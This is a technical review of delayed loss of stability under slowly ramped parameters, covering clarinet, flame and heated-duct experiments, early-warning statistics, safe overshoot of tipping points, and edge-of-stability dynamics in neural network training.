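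The static threshold in this comparison is a calculated value. As the pressure rises, the airflow through the reed first increases and then decreases, and in the model it peaks at one third of the closing pressure. Bergeot and colleagues used this peak to determine the closing pressure before each note began. They then calculated the threshold from the closing pressure and an estimate of the losses in the tube. The note began at a pressure above the calculated threshold, both in the experiment and in simulations of the same model.

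The calculated threshold varies with the ramp rate. It is about 3.97 to 4.07 kilopascals for the three slowest ramps and rises to 4.74 for the fastest, mainly because the inferred closing pressure rises from about 10.1 to 11.8 kilopascals. A true static threshold cannot depend on the ramp rate. Perhaps the reed and the foam lip respond more stiffly when the pressure changes quickly. The delay is measured from the calculated threshold, which shifts by almost 0.8 kilopascals, so any comparison of delays across the six rates depends on correcting for the shift.

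A second experiment stopped the ramp partway. The pressure rose to about 7 kilopascals over 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second and then stayed constant, with 15 runs for each rise time. The note began at about the time the pressure stopped rising. In the slowest version, the pressure had by then been above the static threshold for roughly a third of a second, or about 50 periods of the note. The note grew at about the same rate for every rise time, which is consistent with the linear theory, where the growth rate at a constant pressure depends only on that pressure. The experiment supports the theory's account of growth after the threshold but does not test the contraction before it.

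### What the clarinet model predicts

The step-by-step clarinet model, or map, of the previous section predicts a much longer delay than is measured in the instrument. In *Prediction of the dynamic oscillation threshold of a clarinet model* (2013), Bergeot, Almeida and colleagues put the noise-free exit near 0.9 of the closing pressure for typical playing conditions, which would be about 9 kilopascals or more for the plastic clarinet. They state that delays in artificially blown instruments are shorter than predicted and suggest that turbulence in the airflow is the reason. The onset is a flip bifurcation in the map because the map records one value per half-period of the note. In the continuous instrument, the same alternation is an oscillation that starts at a Hopf bifurcation.

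In simulations of the map, rounding error takes the place of turbulence. When the blowing pressure rose by 0.0001 of the closing pressure per step, 7-digit arithmetic removed the delay entirely, but larger steps produced a delay even at that precision. Bergeot, Almeida and Vergez (2014), in *Effect of the shape of mouth pressure variation on dynamic oscillation threshold*, distinguish a deterministic regime from a sweep-dominant regime, in which noise limits the delay. They judge that real instruments are always far from the deterministic regime.

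They also considered a blowing pressure that levels off gradually toward its final value, as a player's does, instead of rising linearly. Without noise, the note then begins near 0.7 of the closing pressure instead of 0.9 because, as with the decelerating ramps of Baer and Gaekel, the pressure passes quickly through the stable range and spends longer in the unstable one. With noise, the note begins at a higher pressure with the gradual profile than with the linear one. If both profiles reach 99% of their target in the same time, the gradual one crosses the static threshold about three times as fast, and with noise a faster crossing delays the note to a higher pressure. With or without noise, the gradual profile produces a note sooner in time.

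In actual playing, mouth pressure can rise faster than in any of these ramps. When clarinettists start a note with the breath alone, the pressure typically rises within about 40 milliseconds. In a tube like the experimental one, a wave makes only about 13 return trips in that time, so a theory that assumes slow change is at best a rough guide to playing.

The experiments suggest that a static threshold is better measured by slowly lowering the blowing pressure than by raising it. Slowly raising the pressure until the note appears gives too high a value, and calculated thresholds agree better with measurements made as the pressure falls. When the falling pressure reaches the threshold, the oscillation is already large, so it does not first have to grow out of the noise.

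The table compares the conditions of the three experiments.

| Experiment | Ramped quantity and rate | Start | Static threshold | Onset during the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonciolini and colleagues, gas flame | equivalence ratio, +0.055 in 4 s | 0.580 | spread over a range of mixtures | later on average than at fixed mixtures |
| Pavithran and Sujith, heated duct | voltage, 5 to 240 mV/s | 0 W | about 600 W | about 1,070 W at 120 mV/s |
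| Bergeot and colleagues, clarinet | blowing pressure, 0.1 to 2.7 kPa/s | 0.2 kPa | 3.97 to 4.74 kPa, calculated | above the calculated threshold |

### Lasers, chemical mixtures and nerve fibres

Other laboratory systems show a delay or are expected to, but not all of them have a Hopf bifurcation. Scharpf and colleagues reported a delayed transition at the threshold of an argon laser in 1987. That threshold is a steady bifurcation, like the one Erneux and Mandel analysed, so the laser belongs with the pitchfork examples in earlier sections. The experiment shows that a ramped system can remain near an unstable state, but it does not test the part of the theory specific to oscillations.

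The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction undergoes a Hopf bifurcation when its colour starts to oscillate, but Baer and Gaekel studied it by calculation, not by ramping a parameter in an experiment.

Experiments on the squid giant axon come closest to a biological test of the delay. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the axon's repetitive firing begins at a Hopf bifurcation. Jakobsson and Guttman found that the current at which firing began did not simply rise or fall with the speed of the ramp, and the theory offers a plausible explanation. For very slow ramps, noise limits the delay, and a faster ramp lengthens it. For faster ramps, the nerve's state runs ahead of the current, which shortens the delay. Together, these effects would make the firing current highest at some intermediate speed.

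### Neurons that ramp themselves

In a bursting neuron, a slow variable inside the cell takes the place of a parameter varied by an experimenter. Each burst of firing builds up a current that silences the cell. As the current decays, the resting state loses stability, but the cell stays quiet for a while longer, sometimes with small oscillations that grow into the next burst. Two papers from 2026 examine this delay in an eight-variable model of an auditory cortex neuron, in which a potassium current provides the slow ramp. In Wang and Pittman-Polletta (2026), *Dynamical mechanisms of flexible phase-locking in cortical theta oscillators*, the model cell fires about seven times a second by itself but can also follow input pulses that arrive only twice a second. Each pulse increases the potassium current, and the delayed Hopf bifurcation prolongs the silence that follows, so the cell does not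 fire before the next pulse arrives. Without that current, the model cannot follow even 5.5 pulses a second. The delay has little effect when there is no input.

Phan and Wang (2026), in *Mixed-mode bursting oscillations in a three-timescale biophysical neuronal oscillator model*, separately varied the speeds of the potassium current and the voltage. Depending on how far apart the speeds were, the small oscillations before a burst came from a delayed Hopf bifurcation, from a point where the resting state folds over on itself, or from both mechanisms acting together. Small oscillations in a recorded cell are therefore not enough to establish a delayed Hopf bifurcation. The paper analyses a model and reports no new recordings.

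### Memory effect or noise limit

None of these experiments demonstrates the noise-free memory effect. Demonstrating it would require ramps from different starting points, with exits that shift accordingly. The combustor always started at the same mixture, the duct at zero power and the clarinet at 0.2 kilopascals. A delay that increases with ramp rate, as in the duct, suggests noise but does not prove it, because Cantisán and colleagues found the same trend in noise-free equations when the system was held at its starting value before the ramp.

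The contraction that the memory effect would require is stronger evidence for noise. With the constants measured for the plastic clarinet, the map model predicts that a disturbance shrinks by more than a thousand orders of magnitude before the pressure reaches the threshold in the slowest ramp, and by about fifty even in the fastest. Turbulent air in the mouthpiece keeps the disturbance far larger than the model predicts, so the starting pressure cannot influence the exit in these ramps. Bergeot and colleagues note that the measured delays are shorter than the noise-free prediction, which agrees with this.

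In a model by Zhang and colleagues, if the noise is purely multiplicative, the delay is longer when the ramp starts lower, at least over a certain range. But turbulence in a burner or a mouthpiece also acts as additive noise, which erases this memory of the starting point.

An experiment could still look for the memory effect by keeping the contraction small. Suppose each clarinet ramp starts with a deliberate disturbance a thousand times larger than the noise. By a linear estimate, at the fastest rate of 2.7 kilopascals per second, the disturbance stays above the noise if the ramp starts within about 1.3 kilopascals of the static threshold. Ramps from 0.5 and 1 kilopascal below the threshold should then start sounding at clearly different pressures. If they started at the same pressure, noise would be determining the exit even under these favourable conditions.

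## Detecting a crossed threshold and turning back before the jump

During the delay, the output of a ramped system looks the same on both sides of the threshold. In the standard model ramped from μ = −0.5 at ε = 0.01, the deviation is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ at both μ = −0.2 and μ = 0.2, because the growth after the threshold at μ = 0 cancels the contraction just before it. An instrument that detects amplitudes down to 0.001 shows a flat line at both values, and the line first rises near μ = 0.4. By then the jump is ten time units away, and reversing the ramp at the same speed no longer prevents it.

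Engine operators still rely on this kind of monitoring. According to Bonciolini and colleagues, a controller in a gas turbine constantly measures the sound pressure in the chamber and, if it gets too high, changes the operating point or shuts off the fuel. They simulated such a controller in their combustor model. It raised the growth rate at 10 or 50 units per second, then lowered it at 50 units per second once the amplitude reached a danger level. The oscillation died down in both cases, but after the faster ramp the chamber spent twice as long above the danger level and released nine times as much acoustic energy, because the growth rate was already high when the controller reacted.

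### Holding the parameter and waiting

The most direct test is to stop the ramp and see whether an oscillation appears. If the growth rate is positive where the ramp stops, the system must eventually oscillate, but this can take a long time. The table gives waiting times for the example. They are calculated from the linear formula and count an amplitude of 0.1 as the jump.

| μ when the ramp stops | Deviation at that moment | Time to jump, held | Time to jump, ramp continues | Time to jump, held, after a push of 0.01 |
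|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 248 | 45 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 120 | 40 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 52 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 27 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.0011 | 11 | 10 | 6 |

Stopping at μ = 0.2 only postpones the jump, which then comes after about 52 time units instead of 30. The resulting oscillation has an amplitude of 0.45 instead of about 0.7. After a ramp ten times slower, the jump would come 525 time units after stopping at μ = 0.2.

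A hold that is too short therefore makes an unstable state look stable. After 20 time units at μ = 0.2, the deviation has grown 55-fold but is still only 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A hold of length T with no visible deviation rules out only growth rates above ln(r_visible/r_smallest)/T, where r_visible is the smallest deviation the instrument can detect and r_smallest is the smallest the system could plausibly have. If these are 0.001 and 10⁻⁷, such a hold of 100 time units excludes only growth rates above 0.09. Noise shortens the wait because it keeps the deviation from becoming so small. With noise of strength 10⁻³, the wait at μ = 0.2 is only about 6 time units.

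Stopping the ramp abruptly can also shorten the wait before the oscillation appears. If the steady state moves with the parameter, the system lags behind it during the ramp. An abrupt stop leaves the system displaced from the steady state by this lag, and the oscillation grows from that displacement. For ω = 1 and a steady state that moves one unit per unit of μ, the lag at μ = 0.2 is about 0.01, and the oscillation appears after about 12 time units instead of 52. This may partly explain why the note in the clarinet experiment began at about the time the pressure stopped rising.

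An oscillation that appears during a hold does not prove that the parameter has passed the static threshold. Near a subcritical bifurcation, noise can start an oscillation below the threshold, as it did in the combustor at fixed mixtures. Holds also take longer close to the threshold, where disturbances barely decay. Berglund and Gentz point out that a deviation shrinks only like 1/√t at the bifurcation. In the standard model, a deviation of 0.1 would take 150 time units to halve at μ = 0.

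### Applying a small push

The operator can test for a crossed threshold by pushing the system, which replaces the invisible deviation with a visible one. If the operator holds μ at 0.2 and displaces the system by 0.01, the displacement doubles in 3.5 time units, whereas at μ = −0.2 it would halve in that time. This test is much faster than holding μ without a push, which takes 52 time units, and the time it needs does not depend on how small the original deviation had become.

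The push uses up most of the delay. It sets a new starting size for the deviation, so if the ramp continued after the push at μ = 0.2, the jump would come at μ = 0.29 instead of 0.5. The push also makes it harder to turn back. If the operator waits for the deviation to double and then lowers μ at the speed of the original ramp, the deviation keeps growing until μ is back at zero. It peaks at about 0.13, which already counts as a jump. With a smaller push of 0.001, the peak would be about 0.015. The best push is therefore only a few times larger than the noise.

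The test assumes that the push is small, that it excites the direction that is losing stability, and that the operator follows it for long enough. Each assumption can fail:

- Near a subcritical bifurcation, a large push grows even when the steady state is stable. In dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵ at μ = −0.04, any displacement above about 0.20 ends in the large oscillation. The test then gives a false alarm and causes the jump as well.
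- A push in a direction that is still stable decays after the threshold too, which gives a false all-clear.
- Some stable systems amplify a push before they damp it. In du/dt = −0.1u + v, dv/dt = −0.2v, a push of 0.01 in v raises u to 0.025 after about 7 time units, although both eigenvalues are negative. An operator who stopped measuring at that point would report an instability that doesn't exist.

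Just past the threshold, a displacement grows slowly whatever push caused it. At μ = 0.02 it takes 35 time units to double, and ordinary measurement error can hide the growth for much of that time.

### Repeating the ramp at several rates

If the system can survive the jump, an experimenter can ramp it at several rates and estimate the threshold by extrapolating the exits to a ramp rate of zero. When noise controls the exit, the delay shrinks roughly in proportion to √ε, so a plot of the exits against √ε is close to a straight line. For the standard model with noise of 10⁻³, a line through the exits at ε = 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001 on this plot puts the threshold about 0.01 too low. If the exits are plotted against ε instead, a line through the two slowest ramps puts the threshold at about 0.04. The method therefore requires knowing which regime applies, and averaging over many runs because individual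 exits scatter.

Without effective noise, comparing ramps at different rates gives the wrong threshold. The exit is the same at every rate, so an experimenter would naturally mistake it for the static threshold. Changing the starting point exposes the error, unless every ramp starts early enough for the buffer point to set the exit. At least one ramp therefore has to start close to the suspected threshold.

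Each repetition ends in a jump, so the method works only for systems that can be reset, such as a laboratory burner, and not for the climate.

### Variance and autocorrelation

Early warning signals can be computed from a recording alone, whereas the tests so far require someone to interfere with the system. A stable system recovers from random kicks at a rate |μ|, which falls to zero at the threshold, an effect called critical slowing down. When μ is held fixed at values closer and closer to zero from below, the variance σ²/(2|μ|) grows without limit, and the autocorrelation e^(−|μ|Δt) between readings a time Δt apart tends to 1.

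Both formulas assume that the parameter moves slowly enough for the statistics to keep up, which fails near the threshold in a ramp. For σ = 10⁻³ and ε = 0.01, the typical deviation is 0.0010 at μ = −0.5, 0.0015 at −0.2, 0.0030 at the threshold, 0.0067 at 0.1 and 0.031 at 0.2. Nothing in this sequence marks the crossing. Recovery is slow just before the threshold and growth is slow just after it, so the autocorrelation is close to 1 on both sides.

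Pavithran and Sujith tested these signals in their heated duct. They sampled the pressure 10,000 times a second and calculated each statistic over one-second windows. Variance rose steeply only when the sound set in. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the readings are, hardly changed. Kurtosis, which measures how common extreme readings are, fell before the onset in the slowest ramp and rose in faster ones. The autocorrelation between neighbouring readings and the Hurst exponent gave useful warnings. The autocorrelation climbed from near 0 towards 1, and the Hurst exponent fell from between 0.2 and 0.5 towards 0 as the signal became more regular.

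They set the alarm at an autocorrelation of 0.4 or a Hurst exponent of 0.1 and measured the time from the alarm to the onset of the sound. This warning time was proportional to the ramp rate raised to the power −0.76 ± 0.10 for the autocorrelation and −0.84 ± 0.08 for the Hurst exponent, so a tenfold faster ramp cuts it by about 85%. At the faster rate the alarm comes roughly 1.5 times as far from the onset in voltage, but the voltage rises ten times as fast. At slow rates the operator has more time, but the voltage is close to the onset when the alarm comes, so a strong random kick could still trigger the sound early. The exponents hardly changed when they varied the autocorrelation alarm level between 0.2 and 0.8.

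The standard model may explain the exponents' values. If the alarm comes at a fixed distance m below the threshold and noise determines when the system exits, the warning time is m/ε plus a term of order 1/√ε, so a fitted exponent should fall between −1 and −0.5.

It is less clear what the alarm detected. Pavithran and Sujith found that the variance was proportional to 1/(1 − autocorrelation), both in the duct and in a model. Critical slowing down would produce this relation, but so would constant background noise in the recording. If the background has variance m and is uncorrelated from one reading to the next, and an oscillation of variance s hardly changes between neighbouring readings, the autocorrelation is s/(s + m) and the total variance is m/(1 − autocorrelation). An alarm set at an autocorrelation of 0.4 then goes off when the oscillation's variance reaches two thirds of the background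 variance. By then the total variance has risen by only 67%, which is too little to see on a graph scaled to the final sound. If this explanation is right, the alarm would not go off during most of a long, quiet delay.

In the researchers' simulations, autocorrelation depended strongly on the level of background noise. With very little noise, it was already high in the model's quiet state, and with too much, it was 0 whatever the system did. The researchers chose an intermediate level to match the duct. An alarm level that works in one device may therefore fail in another with a different amount of noise.

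Pavithran and Sujith also checked for false warnings in recordings at constant power far below the 600-watt threshold, such as 254 watts, and found none. A harder test would be a duct held just below 600 watts, where the autocorrelation should be high although no jump is coming. Warnings can also be missed. Pavithran and Sujith cite a study that found no slowing down before human epileptic seizures. They also measure warning times to the onset of the sound rather than to the static threshold, so an alarm can come well before the sound but after the threshold has been crossed.

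### The last safe turning point

Suppose the operator in the example turns the ramp round at a value μ_t above zero and goes back at the same speed. The deviation keeps growing on the way back, because the steady state repels until μ is below zero again. The growth above the threshold therefore counts twice, and the largest deviation, reached as μ returns to zero, is

r₀ e^((2μ_t² − μ₀²)/2ε)

The amplitude stays below its starting size r₀ if the parameter turns back at a value μ_t less than |μ₀|/√2, which is 0.354 for μ₀ = −0.5. When the parameter turns back at that limit, the amplitude is 0.0002, a fifth of the 0.001 that the instrument can detect. If an operator turns back at μ = 0.4, when the instrument first detects the oscillation, the jump still occurs as μ falls. The amplitude reaches 0.1 at μ = 0.26 and peaks at about 0.39.

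A faster return raises the limit. If the parameter goes back at speed ε₂, the limit becomes |μ₀|/√(1 + ε/ε₂), which is 0.41 for a return at twice the speed and 0.48 at ten times. Holding the parameter for 10 time units before turning back lowers the limit from 0.354 to 0.31.

The factor of √2 between the jump and the last safe turn still holds when noise controls the exit. With σ = 10⁻³, the jump comes at 0.25 and the last safe turn at 0.18. Noise leaves less room past the threshold, but it raises the amplitude at the last safe turn to about 0.02, so the operator can see the deviation in time.

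If the steady state moves with μ, a sharp turn can itself be dangerous, because the lag behind the steady state must change sign and the mismatch acts as a push of about twice the lag. With ω = 1, ε = 0.01 and a steady state that moves one unit per unit of μ, this lowers the largest μ at which turning back is still safe from 0.354 to about 0.18. Turning gradually, over many rotations of the deviation, makes the pushes cancel.

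### Safe overshoot of a fold

The published conditions for crossing a threshold and coming back safely mostly concern the fold, where the steady state disappears. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, consider a parameter that rises slowly past a fold by at most R, stays above it for a time t_e, and returns. The system escapes tipping if

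d R t_e² ≤ 16

up to a correction that vanishes for slow changes. The constant d is the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the fold, measured just before the fold.

The 16 can be derived from the simplest fold, dx/dt = μ + x². Its recovery rate at a distance |μ| below the fold is 2√|μ|, so d = 4. Let the parameter follow the parabola μ = R − ct². If R = √c, the line x = √c·t is an exact solution. This solution runs from the stable state before the overshoot to the unstable state after it, so it separates the systems that recover from those that run away. The parameter is above zero for t_e = 2√(R/c), which gives R t_e² = 4 and d R t_e² = 16.

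Ritchie and colleagues applied the law to a model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the monsoon shuts down if the land keeps reflecting more than about 53% of incoming sunlight. The present value is 47%. The monsoon survived an overshoot of 0.01 for 8 time units and one of 0.02 for 11. An overshoot of 0.027 for 12.7 was the borderline case, and one of 0.03 for 13.3 ended the monsoon.

For the Hopf bifurcation, the growth accumulated above the threshold must not exceed the contraction accumulated before it. In the example, the triangular excursion accumulates growth of R t_e/2 and the earlier contraction is 12.5, so the condition is R t_e ≤ 25. Halving the overshoot R doubles the time allowed, whereas at a fold it multiplies the time by only 1.4. The last safe turn in the example has R = 0.354 and t_e = 71. A parabolic excursion of the same length past the simple fold could rise to only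 about 0.0008, because the state the system was following no longer exists past a fold.

The limit at a fold depends on d, a property of the system that an operator can estimate in advance. Ritchie and colleagues obtain the recovery rate from the autocorrelation a of a recording as (1 − a)/Δt, but this works only close to the fold, and the fold's location must already be known. At a Hopf bifurcation, the limit depends instead on the history of the ramp or on the noise. With noise of 10⁻³ in the example, the limit on R t_e falls from 25 to about 6. A fold also gives some warning during a safe overshoot. In the monsoon model the humidity dipped and then recovered, while in the Hopf example there is no such sign.

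The inverse-square law holds for small overshoots. For larger ones, the time allowed past the threshold falls more steeply, as the overshoot raised to a power between −1/2 and −1, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024). Ritchie and colleagues found that with noise, tipping can occur even if the parameter never reaches the fold, and becomes almost certain if the parameter changes very slowly compared with the noise.

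Sometimes another system drives the forcing, so nobody decides when to turn back. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) studies a fast system that a slower one pushes past a fold as the slower one itself tips. Its examples pair the Atlantic overturning circulation with the Amazon rainforest or the Greenland ice sheet. Whether the fast system recovers depends on the strength of the coupling and on how much slower the other system is. The criterion again requires a small, slow overshoot.

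An operator can change the system so that its output keeps up with the parameter instead of timing a retreat, as Berglund's controller does at a Hopf bifurcation. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) examine this for satellite launches in *Averting 'Gravity'*. In their model, orbital debris stays low for a while after the launch rate passes a fold, then jumps. The lag is longer when the launch rate grows more slowly, so operators who wait for the debris count to rise react too late. In one example, they would have to cut launches by about a quarter after the jump to bring debris back down.

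They compare two rules that limit launches according to the debris count. The least restrictive rule that removes the jump lengthens the lag, from about 385 to 1,250 time units in a very slow ramp. However, the count then rises steadily, and lowering the launch rate reverses the rise. A stricter rule, which admits fewer launches as soon as any debris accumulates, shortens the lag to about 2.5 time units at every ramp rate they tried, but it blocks more launches.

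## Delayed instability in neural network training

Training a neural network can also carry a system past a stability threshold without anyone adjusting a control parameter. A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples. As the weights change, the shape of the loss around them changes too, and this can act as a slow ramp in a control parameter.

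### Why a training step can be too long

Gradient descent, the basic training method, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the length of the move. Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately ½λx² plus a constant, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope there is λx, so one step turns x into

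x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If the learning rate η times the curvature λ is 0.5, the distance to the minimum halves at each step. If ηλ is 1.9, each step overshoots the minimum and ends on the other side at 90% of the previous distance, so the weights flip from side to side as they settle. At 2.1 they still flip, but the distance grows by 10% per step. The minimum is therefore unstable when ηλ exceeds 2. The direction with the largest curvature, which is called the sharpness, reaches this limit first. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a sharpness of 200.

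Sharpness usually rises during training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that in full-batch training, where every step uses all the training examples, the sharpness rises to the limit 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The weights then begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction, but the sharpness stays near the limit and the loss keeps falling on average. When they lowered the learning rate, which raises the limit, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), larger training sets, deeper networks and larger batches strengthen this rise.

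The control parameter is thus the product of learning rate and sharpness. R is this product divided by its limit, so the static threshold is at R = 1. R ramps up when either the learning rate or the sharpness rises while the other stays fixed.

### Period doubling under a slow ramp

The instability at R = 1 is a period doubling (or flip), like the onset of sound in the clarinet map, not a Hopf bifurcation. In gradient descent, a single real eigenvalue, 1 − ηλ, passes −1. In the discrete-time counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation, the magnitude of a pair of complex eigenvalues passes 1, and the deviation rotates by some angle at each step as it grows. If the loss flattens away from the minimum, the growing oscillation in gradient descent can settle into a cycle that repeats every two steps.

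As in the clarinet map, the entry-exit relation holds for flips if the growth rate is replaced by the logarithm of the factor by which the deviation changes at each step. Bergeot and colleagues took this method from Claude Baesens's *Slow sweep through a period-doubling cascade* (1991). Raymond Kapral and Paul Mandel had already studied a swept map with period doubling in *Bifurcation structure of the nonautonomous quadratic map* (1985).

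The delay can persist even if the minimum moves during the ramp. The deviation from the minimum changes sign at every step, so the successive pushes from this movement nearly cancel, much as they do under rotation at a Hopf bifurcation.

For gradient descent the factor is 1 − 2R. A ramp that starts at R = 0.9 then exits at about 1.107, nearly as far above 1 as it started below. With a learning rate of 0.01, a deviation present at a sharpness of 180 would regain its size at about 221, past the stability limit of 200.

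### What momentum does to the delay

*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, October 2026) applied this theory to gradient descent with momentum. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. With the common coefficient of 0.9, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. Gradients of alternating sign largely cancel in this average, which damps the flips and raises the limit on ηλ from 2 to 38.

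It also changes how fast deviations shrink and grow. The table gives the factor by which the size of a deviation changes per step.

| R | Gradient descent | With momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.77 |

Below the threshold, momentum makes the deviation rotate and shrink by a factor of √0.9 per step, a growth rate of −0.0527, at almost any curvature. The rotation stops at R ≈ 0.9993, where the two complex eigenvalues meet on the real axis. One of them then passes −1 at R = 1, so stability is still lost through a flip bifurcation. Above the threshold, the growth rate rises steeply, to 0.15 at R = 1.01 and 0.57 at R = 1.1.

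Growth above the threshold is much faster than contraction below it, so the delay is far shorter than the distance from the start to the threshold. For a ramp from R = 0.5, the accumulated contraction is about 0.0527 × 0.5 = 0.026, and growth cancels it at R = 1.080. For a ramp from 0.1, this happens at 1.118. If R rises by 0.003 per step, the ramp from 0.5 spends 167 steps below the threshold, and the deviation shrinks about 6,500-fold. Growth reverses this in only 27 steps above the threshold.

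### A controlled sweep in a network

Itin tested the prediction on a network with two hidden layers and about 118,000 weights, trained on 2,000 small images of clothing. He trained it for 1,500 full-batch steps at R = 0.5, then measured the sharpness every five steps and adjusted the learning rate at every step so that R rose almost linearly. To create a deviation of known size, he made a second copy of the network, displaced it slightly along the sharpest direction, and gave both copies the same learning rates. The deviation was the distance between the copies along that direction.

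He ran 84 ramps with starts between 0.1 and 0.97 and ramp rates between 0.001 and 0.1 per step, and excluded three. He compared each with the linear equation for the sharpest direction, using the measured sharpness and no fitted constants. The deviation shrank by up to eight orders of magnitude and then grew back. In all 81 ramps, it regained its starting size at the same step in the network and in the equation. The median ramp's largest mismatch was 0.041%. The mismatch stayed below about 2% except at the slowest rate, where it reached 25% near the point where the deviation was smallest. In a test run, a smaller displacement and more frequent sharpness measurements cut that error to 1.9% without changing the step at which the deviation regained its starting size.

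The exit point also depended on where the ramp started. At a ramp rate of 0.003, starting at 0.1 led to an exit at 1.115, and starting at 0.9 led to an exit at 1.020. The entry-exit relation gives 1.118 and 1.029. This is the noise-free memory effect, which the laboratory experiments did not test. However, Itin's system is a deterministic computation in double precision, which has much less noise than a burner.

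The two-copy design makes the test cleaner than real training, because both copies receive the same pushes during descent and most of these cancel in the difference. In the three excluded ramps, which all started at 0.5 and used the slowest rate, the undisplaced copy began to flip by itself, and its oscillation reached the size of the displacement before the planted deviation had regrown. An ordinary run has only one copy, so its own oscillation is the one that matters. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic of contraction and growth near a trained minimum, but it measured only the memory of a planted disturbance.

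### Noise and the visible size of the oscillation

Itin then added random noise to the second copy's gradients. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ per weight, the exit still moved with the starting point, from 1.090 to 1.020. At 10⁻⁷, every ramp that started at 0.5 or below exited between 1.05 and 1.06. At 10⁻⁵, the deviation never fell below its starting size and counted as an exit as soon as R passed 1. With noise alone, faster ramps and weaker noise delayed the exit, as in other noise-limited ramps.

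At these exits, the displacement has only returned to its original size, which was 10⁻⁶ in the ramps that Itin illustrates. With the network's sharpness of about 208, a displacement of that size adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to a loss of 0.016, which is too little to notice. A displacement of 0.01 would add about 0.01, which is easy to see. By Itin's formula for noisy ramps, R would reach about 1.08 by the time the displacement grew from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 at a ramp rate of 0.003. Noise can therefore remove the delay's dependence on where the ramp started and still leave a visible delay, as long as the noise is weak and the ramp is fast enough.

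### When the sharpness rises by itself

In ordinary training, the oscillation changes the control parameter, the sharpness λ, whereas a burner's pressure does not move its fuel valve. Suppose the weights flip between two points at a distance δ on either side of a valley floor. The average loss at the two points is higher than on the floor by about ½δ²λ. Descending this average loss moves the weights towards smaller λ, so a larger oscillation reduces the sharpness faster. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee named this effect self-stabilization in 2023, and it explains why full-batch training usually stays near the threshold instead of diverging.

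A delay would let R climb above 1 before the oscillation is large enough to push back. Itin looked for such an overshoot in full-batch runs where the sharpness rose by itself. In a small image network trained with plain momentum, R rose by at most about 0.01 per step at the crossing and peaked at no more than 1.06. In ResNet-32, a deeper network for images, the overshoot grew with the speed of the crossing over 15 runs, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The nine fastest runs peaked at 2.0 to 3.6 times the threshold, and the six slower ones at 1.17 or less. (Some of these runs used the optimizer modifications that are the preprint's main subject, and the peaks count the step sizes actually applied.)

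The trend agrees with a delay, but in 11 of the 15 runs the peak lay above the range that the simplified model allows, and Itin states that he has not identified what determines its size. The theory assumes a slow ramp, so it may not apply where the sharpness more than doubles within a few dozen steps. Itin also warns that the sharpest direction of other networks may behave less linearly than it did in his controlled test, which he ran close to a well-trained state.

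Itin is the preprint's only author, the networks are small, and no independent group appears to have repeated the sweep. He used AI assistants to program, run and analyse the experiments, says he checked the results himself, and promises to release the code and data. Other studies support the setting of these experiments more than the delay itself. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and saw a two-step oscillation become irregular as the learning rate grew. Several curvatures were then 5% to 14% above the limit of 2/η, while the curvature along the step matched it, so a sharpness above 2/η does not by itself show that training is about to leave its current state. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) likewise reports that networks trained on real images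 show broad bands of fluctuating sharpness, without the sequence of period doublings that simple maps produce.

### Training on small batches, at scale

Large models usually train on a small random batch at each step. In this setting, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the quantity settling at 2/η is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, while the sharpness of the full loss stays lower. Oscillation is also weaker evidence that the learning rate is too high, because batch noise can keep the loss oscillating even when it is not (*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2026).

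Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined language models with up to 787 million weights. At saved points in each run, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several learning rates. They first removed directions of negative curvature, which make the approximation diverge at any learning rate. In one illustrated case, the approximation remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. At most saved points, divergence began near 1.0 times the actual rate, so these models trained close to the threshold. The exceptions were when the learning rate was very small, as it is late in a run, or when the batches were too small. If an instability were delayed, the approximation would diverge at the actual learning rate while the real loss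 stayed steady. Such a delay could easily fall between widely spaced saved points, since Itin's controlled delays lasted only tens of steps at moderate ramp rates.

The closest relative of the entry-exit relation at this scale concerns warmup, the usual practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, consider a direction of fixed curvature that is stable for most of the warmup but unstable at the final learning rate. The deviation shrinks on the way up and grows afterwards. If α is the final value of ηλ, the deviation has not grown by the end of the run provided that warmup takes up at least the fraction

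α ln(α − 1) / (α + ln(α − 1))

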